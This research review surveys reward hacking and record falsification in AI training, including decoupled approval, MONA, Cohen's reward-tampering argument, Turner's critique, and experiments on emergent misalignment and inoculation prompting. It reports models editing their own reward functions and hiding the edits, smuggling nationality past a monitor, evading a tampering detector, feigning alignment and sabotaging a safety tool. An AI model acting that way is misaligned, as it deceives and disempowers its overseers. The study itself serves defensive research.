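*Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011) presents the economic model closest to a forged test report. A worker chooses how hard to work, which affects the chance of good and bad signals, and can replace some of the bad signals with counterfeits. If counterfeiting is free and imitates effort perfectly, every contract pays a worker who counterfeits at least as well as one who works hard. The employer therefore offers no contract, and the market disappears even though nobody commits fraud.

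Clausen proves that when fraud is imperfect, the employer can always replace a contract that leads to fraud with one that doesn't, and get the same effort at no greater cost. When the worker honestly presents a bad signal, the new contract pays what the counterfeit would have brought. If the result of the fraud was uncertain, the new contract is cheaper, because the employer no longer has to compensate a risk-averse worker for that risk. The proof assumes that the worker can't suppress a counterfeit and try again.

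In Clausen's worked example, a lazy worker always produces signal A, and a diligent one produces A, B or C with equal probability. The worker can freely turn an A into a B. The best contract then pays the same for A and B, and more for C, the only signal that nobody can fake. A genuine B is as good a sign of effort as C, but the employer can't tell it from an altered A. If the worker's satisfaction is the square root of pay and the alternative to the job is worth nothing, the possibility of faking doubles the average wage from 1.5 to 3, because the employer has to concentrate the whole reward on C.

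The same reasoning suggests rewarding a coding agent for admitting failure. In the running example, honest work has a penalty of 0.3 and succeeds 60% of the time, and faking a report has a penalty of 0.1. If an agent's honest attempt has failed and it gets no reward for admitting this, it gains by faking whenever the scorer accepts more than 10% of false reports. If the trainer instead gives a reward of just under 0.5 for an admitted failure, trying first is still slightly better than giving up at once, and the agent doesn't gain by faking at any stage unless the scorer accepts at least about 60% of false reports.

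Rewarding admitted failure weakens the incentive to lie, but it also weakens the incentive to work. It doesn't help when the scorer accepts 95% of false records, because the trainer would have to give an admitted failure a reward of 0.85, and no agent would then try. Even a reward of 0.5 almost removes the advantage of working over giving up.

Severe penalties carry the opposite risk, because they can encourage concealment. Clausen argues that poorly designed incentives led DigiNotar, an internet security company, to try to cover up a break-in, which ended in its bankruptcy.

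### How strong should the reward be?

A small model shows how far a designer should go. Let the record be

m = e + f + noise,

where e is genuine effort, f is falsification, and the noise averages zero. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the designer, and falsification is worth nothing. The agent receives b for each unit of the record. Effort costs the agent ce²/2 and falsification costs kf²/2, so each extra unit of either is more expensive than the last. Both sides care only about averages.

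The agent maximises b(e + f) − ce²/2 − kf²/2. An extra unit of effort earns b and costs ce, so the agent stops at e = b/c. In the same way it stops falsifying at f = b/k. The payment only moves value from the designer to the agent, so the total surplus is what the effort is worth minus both costs:

S = b/c − b²/(2c) − b²/(2k).

This is highest when 1/c − b/c − b/k = 0, which gives

b = k/(c + k).

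With c = 1, the results are as follows.

| Cost of falsifying, k | Best b | Effort | Falsification | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying is impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.045 |

When falsifying is easy (k = 0.1), the designer should set the reward rate at about an eleventh of the full rate, and even then loses over 90% of the possible surplus. The full rate (b = 1) would be far worse, because the agent would do one unit of work and ten of falsification, for a surplus of −4.5.

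Lowering the rate of pay, b, doesn't reduce the share of the record that is false, because the ratio of falsification to effort is c/k whatever b is. At k = 0.1, about 91% of the record is false. Lower pay helps only because the value of the work falls in proportion to b while the waste falls with b². Protecting the record helps more. Raising k from 0.1 to 1 would increase the surplus by about 0.2, so a designer should spend no more than that on the protection.

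The model optimistically assumes that the only harm from falsification is the agent's wasted effort. If each false unit also does harm h, for instance because somebody relies on a broken program, the best rate falls to (k − hc)/(c + k). With c = 1 and k = 0.1, a harm of 0.1 per unit reduces the best rate to zero. The designer should then offer no reward for the record, much as Clausen's employer offers no contract.

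### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Multiplying every reward by 0.09 does not change which policy earns the most, so b matters in training only if the agent has something to weigh the reward against. A worker weighs it against effort, and a language model is usually trained with a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the reward.

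The standard measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the trusted policy's, then averages these logarithms over the new policy's actions. With a penalty of λ per unit of divergence, the best policy multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each action by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

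Suppose the trusted policy fakes one report in 1,000, for a net reward of 0.85, and otherwise works honestly, for a net reward of 0.30. The trained policy then fakes about 1.5% of its reports with λ = 0.2, about 20% with λ = 0.1, and about 98% with λ = 0.05. The penalty applies just as much to honest inventiveness. If the trusted policy found a brilliant solution once in 1,000 attempts, and that solution also earned 0.85, training would adopt it no more readily than the forgery.

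Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when such a penalty is certain to help. They assume that the measured reward is correlated with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters. In their traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars are driven roughly as humans drive them. They define reward hacking as maximising the measured reward in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. They prove that maximising the measured reward minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty.

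Their penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. It compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose, which matters because one unusual command among hundreds can take an agent somewhere the base policy never goes. The penalty also uses the chi-squared divergence, which increases much faster than the KL divergence for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If a policy always does what the base policy does once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. For something the base policy does once in a million times, the KL divergence only doubles, while the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

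Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human preferences. Penalties that compared situations led to higher true reward in all four. In some, they found it hard to set a penalty on actions alone that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement.

These results take the base policy as given. In practice, designers usually trust the policy of careful people, and the base policy is a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation doesn't ensure staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the imitator can't rule that out and so assigns the action a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence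 from the people is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and favours short ones. When something happens for the first time, the imitator can't rule out that people would respond by doing whatever maximises the agent's reward. If describing this response and its trigger takes 20 extra bits of program, the imitator gives the response a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent can then switch to maximising reward and incur a total penalty of only about 20 bits over its lifetime.

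More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the open model Mixtral. They found that the trained model exploited the fact that Mixtral still gives simple behaviour some probability, and they describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute one in practice.

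### Approval of an action the agent didn't take

A penalty on unusual behaviour reduces the reward for both work and forgery, while decoupled approval tries to remove only the reward for forgery. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a supervisor who rates individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore learn to choose the highest-rated action at each step without adding up later rewards.

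If the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, the agent may still gain by tampering with the rating. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust the probability of the rated action.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently chooses each half the time. The training process receives the following average ratings.

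| Action rated | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Under decoupled approval, tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so honest work keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be with accurate ratings, provided that tampering shifts the rating by the same amount whichever action the supervisor is asked about.

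They acknowledge that this condition is strong. An agent might instead do something that raises the supervisor's opinion of that action alone. If tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of honest work, the average rating of tampering is 10 times the probability p that the agent tampers, which exceeds 1 once p is above 10%. An agent that rarely tampers at the start would still learn to work honestly, but one that tampers often would learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this weaker sort is possible but don't prove one.

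The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world, where agents collected apples and could unlock a door to reach a larger apple. The feedback passed through movable objects in that world, so an agent could alter it. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10. In place of a human supervisor, they used a network trained on the true rewards. The network was not designed to discourage tampering.

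| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

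Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agents in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, which suggests that a rate of about 6% is accidental. Most of the improvement came from rating one step at a time, which removed the incentive to look for opportunities to tamper. Agents rated this way still tampered when an opportunity lay on their route, and decoupling reduced this further.

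The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that wasn't trained against it. Agents trained against it learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval lowered the return by about 7% in the better of its two versions. The loss would probably be larger in real use, because the simulated supervisor had already learned the task from the true rewards. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. And a person may find it harder to judge an action whose results nobody will observe.

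### Approving steps in advance

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to language models. An overseer rates how useful each step is likely to be, and training adjusts that step using only this rating and any immediate reward, not later results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

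The method targets hacks that require several steps, such as disabling a check early on and exploiting its absence later. Preparing a hack earns no reward by itself, so the agent has no reason to learn the preparation. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack, as long as they see no particular merit in the first step.

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA produced better programs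 with a lower measured reward. Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, in a monitored step, and then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and cash flow 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor, so its summaries were carrying the nationality in a hidden form. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's score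 fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same.

The third used a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, since ignorance can't explain why an agent avoids a hack it already knows.

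All three environments are small, and the researchers designed them to contain a tempting multi-step hack. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. The trainer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. The agent can still do better than it would by imitating an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the ratings correctly predict how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert.

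In January 2025, the MONA paper advised developers not to use the method on then-current systems, whose hacks people could still notice and correct. The Hugging Face break-in eighteen months later makes MONA's drawbacks easier to justify.

### Influencing the approver

Approval is itself a record, and an agent can try to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has no incentive to affect later states or rewards, but may still have an incentive to make the current step look better than it is. A chatbot that flatters its users does this in a single reply. Letting the agent explain its reasons may help the overseer judge the step, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer.

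The method still prevents an agent from raising a rating by altering a log or a sensor after the overseer has given it. The agent can only try to persuade the overseer within one step, which the overseer can examine before anything has happened. In the model above, the designer has made most kinds of falsification worthless, and the cost k of the remaining kind depends on how hard the overseer is to fool. Unless the overseer is easily impressed, this is better than basing the reward on a test report that the agent can rewrite.

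Overseers who rate every step are expensive, so trainers will want to replace them with models. Heath tried this in the camera grid, using simple classifiers trained on past examples to estimate whether an action was part of intended or hacking behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

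Basing the ratings on results would make them more informative, but it brings the hacking back. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the rating depended on how successful that decision was. The agent again learned to slip nationality into its summaries, this time for the other model to use.

Results can influence a reward even when it is based on a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden clue to nationality, correctly forecast a high score and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it was there.

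## Does training on records produce a system that pursues the record?

Suppose a coding agent has trained on a thousand tasks, and the test report was accurate every time. The agent may have learned to write working programs or to obtain passing reports, and this history fits both possibilities equally well. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when they get a chance to falsify a report.

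### The argument from ambiguity

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent will resolve this ambiguity by pursuing the record. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Cohen described their central thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box solves the problem of measuring the outcome, but the number still has to reach the agent. The designer points a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward.

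The agent has no model of the world to begin with, so it has to work out what its rewards depend on. At least two hypotheses fit everything it has observed:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that the camera picks up.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so more data of the same kind cannot favour either. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts that the reward will stay at 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts that it will rise to 1. Because the reward comes through the camera, it rises to 1, and the agent now has a reason to leave the card there.

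The designer can't correct the agent by sending different rewards. If a supervisor notices the card and sets the reward to 0, the agent only learns another fact about which rewards arrive, namely that cards lead to low rewards when a supervisor notices them. According to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this.

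Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 1% and expects a reward of 0.6 per step from ordinary work. If it tries the card for one step, it loses at most 0.6 if the box hypothesis is right, and gains 0.4 on every later step if the camera hypothesis is right. The test is worthwhile if the agent plans for more than about 150 further steps. At a probability of one in a million, it would need to plan for about 1.5 million. An agent with a long enough horizon can therefore have reason to run the test even if it starts out very sceptical, while one that plans only a few steps ahead would never run it.

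### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The paper relies on six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each is to fail for very advanced agents whose developers mostly make no effort to avoid the problem. He deliberately made the estimates generous to people who think the problem won't arise. The first percentage in the last column is the chance that the assumption fails for at least the share of agents shown in brackets.

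| Assumption | What it contributes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It thinks of the camera hypothesis | 10% (5% of agents) |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs a test that is worth running | 40% (40%) |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis | It takes the hypothesis seriously | 25% (35%) |
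| 4. Testing the hypotheses is possible and cheap | The test is worth running | 30% (30%) |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it | Some way of controlling the reward exists | 15% (10%) |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in a game it is possible to win | People can't stop it | 5% (1%) |

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will test the camera and act on the result. The last two concern whether it would succeed against human opposition. Cohen's prediction of catastrophe depends on these two, but an agent could pursue the record even if they were false.

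Designers can deliberately make the second and fourth assumptions false. An agent that stays close to imitating people may not run a test that a rational planner would, and an agent with a short horizon would give up much of the reward it plans for by running even a brief test. Both methods belong to the fourth view. Cohen is more sceptical of belief-based reward, which he thinks would require designers to write an accurate model of the world by hand.

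Whether the third assumption holds depends on where the agent works. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only played chess would probably be strongly biased towards the intended goal. A world that consists of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer on it, a simulated board inside the computer and a memory cell that stores the result. An agent that does economically useful work has to model the planet anyway, so the hypothesis about the memory cell requires little extra description.

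The first assumption is the most controversial because Cohen takes it to include hypotheses about where reward comes from. An agent might model the camera accurately without having any goal about what it records.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained system does not optimise reward. When developers train a language model with rewards, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The network need not value the reward or even receive it as an input.

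In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash away. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, bins and the movement of its arm, so the button press strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training hasn't made it want the button pressed. If it pressed the button itself, it would gradually turn into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash alone, which a robot that cares about trash has a reason to avoid. It might still want to control the button to protect its existing goal, since people could otherwise use the button to retrain it.

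Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce reward seekers, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people try to have as many children as possible.

Turner and Cohen describe different kinds of agent. Cohen's agent predicts the reward each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, so it pursues reward by construction. Turner's agent is a trained network, and what it pursues depends on which computations training happened to strengthen. Current language models are closer to Turner's description. Cohen's argument applies to them only if training gives them something like a planner that aims at reward.

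Cohen thinks training on records will produce a system that pursues the record, because some tasks can't be done well otherwise. He imagines an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence about what counts as success, test its guesses and then act on them, which amounts to optimising reward deliberately. Cohen expects the agent to then try this strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too. The example shows that a capable agent must be able to learn from reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would accept reward from any source. A person who learns a new game from its scoreboard in the same way may still see no point in editing the scoreboard to get a high score.

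Cohen also objects to arguments from human psychology. He thinks people don't devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system partly because they have inborn drives that they didn't learn from reward. A system trained only by reward would have no such drives. This objection is somewhat persuasive, although Turner's account of human values does include inborn reward circuits. Language models fall between these two cases, since they acquire many habits by imitating human text before anyone rewards them.

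One of Turner's original arguments, made in 2022, was that reward seeking could hardly take hold early in training, because the system would not yet know what a reward was. Turner withdraws this argument in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, because a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early, lead to rewarded actions and grow stronger.

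Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake. The prediction would be wrong if someone trained a system that tried to influence the reward signal itself and that, when it could either get the reward without doing the task or do the task without getting the reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time. The system would have to make that choice in varied settings and without being told to.

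### Three things a system might pursue

A trainer who uses record-based reward has reason to worry well before a system reaches Turner's threshold. A coding agent could pursue a working program, a passing report or the reward number, and each aim would lead it to behave differently when it can cheat.

| What the agent pursues | Falsifies a test report | Overwrites the stored reward |
|---|---|---|
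| A working program | No | No |
| A passing report | Yes | No |
| The reward number | Yes | Yes |

Turner's prediction concerns only the reward number. The later essay describes the cheating seen in recent models as a search for unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In a reply to it, one reader suggested that models like o3 do want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what the scorer rewards than to what the user intended, and includes tampering with test code. Such a model pursues a passing report rather than the number. Another reader asked why the distinction should matter, since a deployed model usually has no stored reward to overwrite. It matters very little to someone who relies on test reports, because either aim leads to false ones. It matters more to someone deciding what to protect during training, because only a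 system that pursues the number has a reason to attack the scorer when an accurate report would have passed anyway.

Behaviour alone often can't show which aim a model has. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may only mean that it wants to do well. It may also be repeating a phrase from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal. The experiments below are weaker evidence about what the models wanted than about which kinds of training make cheating more common.

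### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models were much weaker than current ones. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises it. The training tasks started with flattery of a user's political views. In a later task, the model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the last setting, it had access to a version of its own training code, including the reward function. The researchers observed the model's behaviour in this setting but never trained it there.

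The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward function in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 cases expected at the first model's rate. Practice at small cheats therefore made the model more likely to commit a larger one that nobody had rewarded.

Turner sees the result as support for the 2022 argument, because the reward function was plainly editable and the model almost always left it alone. A system whose main aim was the reward number would have tampered far more often. The later essay gives the count as 8 in about 33,000 rather than 45, but the argument holds for either figure. Turner's reading and the first one can both be right, since the first is about what increased the rate rather than how low it remained.

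The conditions favoured tampering, because the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space for reasoning. Standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop flattering users lowered the rate substantially, but not to zero. Because this training did not involve tampering, the reduction is further evidence of a link between the small cheats and the large one.

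### Hacking that spread to other behaviour

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, from Anthropic and Redwood Research, reported a similar spread after training on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. They started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it descriptions of some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it on the coding tasks, where the cheats worked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reproduces the abstract and the researchers' summary.

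The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on the code for the same research project, it tried to sabotage it by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour.

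Pursuit of the record doesn't easily explain this, because sabotaging a research tool and helping a malicious user earned the model no reward. A better explanation is that training strengthened a broader picture of what sort of system the model was. In the text it had learned from, those who cheat against their instructions tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding a cheat that the model recognises as forbidden also makes other untrustworthy behaviour more likely.

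If so, the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour should depend on what the cheating means, not just how often it happens. The researchers tested this with a method they called inoculation prompting. During training, they added a line to the model's instructions, which in some versions presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The actions and rewards were of the same kind as before, and only their meaning in context had changed.

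Other remedies show where the model learns the lesson. Making the cheats impossible worked, and making them fail about half the time roughly halved the effect. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help. This is a problem for trainers who follow the third view and discard falsified episodes, because the model may still learn the lesson from the episodes that remain.

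The drawback of giving a model permission to cheat is that it goes on cheating. Oliver Habryka objected, in an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, that a developer can tell a model that cheating is fine in a game-like exercise, but not on a task that matters. Vie, who tests models at OpenAI, replied that important tasks ought to be checkable by other means, and that a model that cheats without malice is safer than one that cheats with it. This reply is reasonable when other checks exist, but a trainer who has to rely on the record has none, so a permission prompt leaves the original problem unsolved.

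### A replication on open models

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's training tasks and model weights are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with public models and data. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheating. They also trained comparison models on the same problems with the cheats disabled.

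Cheating was easy to reproduce as long as the models had information on how to cheat. When the instructions described the cheats and included a request not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. When the information came only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

This difference is consistent with a model finding a cheat by chance and training then reinforcing it. Before reinforcement learning, the models that had read the documents cheated very rarely unless someone encouraged them, and the original models never did. If a model tries a cheat on average once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it finds the cheat is about 10% within 1,000 attempts and 63% within 10,000. This may also explain why EleutherAI's models were slow to exploit their scorers unless a prompt suggested it.

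The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent than in Anthropic's experiment. Golechha and colleagues averaged the misbehaviour rate over six tests. In the worst run that relied on documents alone, the average was 12.8%, mostly because of a 65% rate on one test in which the model could blame a colleague. The rate was between 2.5% and 5.5% on the three other tests for which they list results. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

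Some of the misbehaviour may not have come from cheating. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect. In runs that mistakenly combined the documents with the descriptions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved significantly less than before.

Permission prompts also gave weaker results. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each with a different instruction, ranging from a request to cheat to a warning against it. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when they asked it to. Misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what we would expect from Anthropic's result, but they describe the pattern as unclear. This is not strong evidence against the remedy, because they ran each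 instruction only once and a training penalty may have suppressed misbehaviour throughout. It does suggest that the benefit depends on the model or on details of the training.

A model can learn to cheat without writing any reasoning about the scorer. In several runs, a model worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat without mentioning it. In the few runs that Golechha and colleagues compared, this happened more often with a stronger penalty for departing from the original policy. They suggest that a cheat that never appears in the reasoning may be closer to a memorised habit, which might be why it spreads less. In other runs, mentions of cheating in the reasoning rose as cheating did.

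### How long a permission lasts

Two papers from October 2025 share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* and help to explain when permission works. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tested whether prompts that produce more bad behaviour before training work better. The correlation between how much bad behaviour a prompt produced and how well it worked was 0.57 for cheating on programming tasks, and ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in three other settings. We would expect this if, when a prompt already makes a model cheat, training does less to change how the model behaves without that prompt. The prompt should not have this effect on a model that ignores it. None of the permission prompts made an early Qwen model cheat, apparently because it had never learned to follow instructions.

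However, the suppressed behaviour is still there. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) found that other prompts could bring it back fairly easily. After a model was trained on insecure code with a permission prompt, an instruction stating that it writes secure code could still trigger broad misbehaviour.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured how reminders of a training setting affect a model's behaviour. The researchers taught a model an invented word for a setting where bad behaviour was expected, then used the word during later training. Without any reminder, the model misbehaved at a rate of 0.21 on tests similar to its training and 0.17 on less similar ones. Mentioning a quarantine raised these rates to 0.51 and 0.37, and mentioning a sandbox raised them to 0.38 and 0.27. Even a prompt that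 negated the original permission often raised the rates, though the size of the increase varied widely between runs.

The sandbox result is the most troubling for coding agents, because they routinely work in sandboxes and their instructions often mention this. Developers may not be able to identify risky phrases reliably by searching for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produce in a model. Prompts that brought back suppressed behaviour tended to produce activity similar to that during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. If the finding holds more widely, developers would need access to a model's internal activity to find out which instructions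 undo a permission.

### Hacking learned from honest answers

A permission prompt is present in training and absent later. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) did nearly the reverse in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, and their model cheated more after training only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong test, and it did so 28% of the time when the instructions encouraged it.

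The researchers then kept only the honest solutions, 146 in all, and inspected them by hand. They removed the encouragement from the instructions and trained the model to reproduce its own reasoning and answers. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more than before, and almost as much as a model trained only on cheating answers with the encouragement left in. When the researchers kept the encouragement and trained on honest answers, cheating fell.

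The reasoning that preceded the answers seems to explain this. In half of it the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. No instruction in training accounted for this focus on tests, so the model learned it as a habit, which sometimes led it to write a special case on later problems. Training on the same honest answers also raised cheating in GPT-4o. It lowered cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a great deal to begin with, but training with the encouragement left in place lowered it more.

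Turner, who advised the project, considers this a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action itself. One reader pointed out that the training directly rewarded written reasoning about tests, so it is unsurprising that the model wrote more of it. Turner's original claim was about computations inside the network, which may differ from what the model writes down. The researchers did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have helped to separate the two.

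The experiment also trained the model to imitate selected answers rather than using reinforcement learning with a running scorer, and it covered one type of task. Azarbal and colleagues doubt that this effect is why leading models cheat. But the experiment shows that an accurate scorer may not be enough. In terms of the coding example, every record was true and every reward was correct, yet the agent still became more likely to pursue the passing report.

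### A reward the agent can trigger itself

Language models bring a great deal of prior knowledge to training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used small agents with no such knowledge in a grid where they had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent received an internal reward for satisfying four "needs", which it could meet by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one or opening a door. The unmet needs add up to

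V = Σ w × h²,

where h is the level of each need, between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. The internal reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Metoyer had chosen the weights by an automated search for values that helped agents learn.

Metoyer then added an action that sets every need to zero without penalty. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the levels that the reward function reads. The agents' success averaged over all of training was 0.829 in 20 runs without the action and 0.136 in 20 runs with it. The number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to four. Agents in a separate set of runs with no internal reward averaged 0.286, so agents that could trigger their own reward apparently did worse than agents without one.

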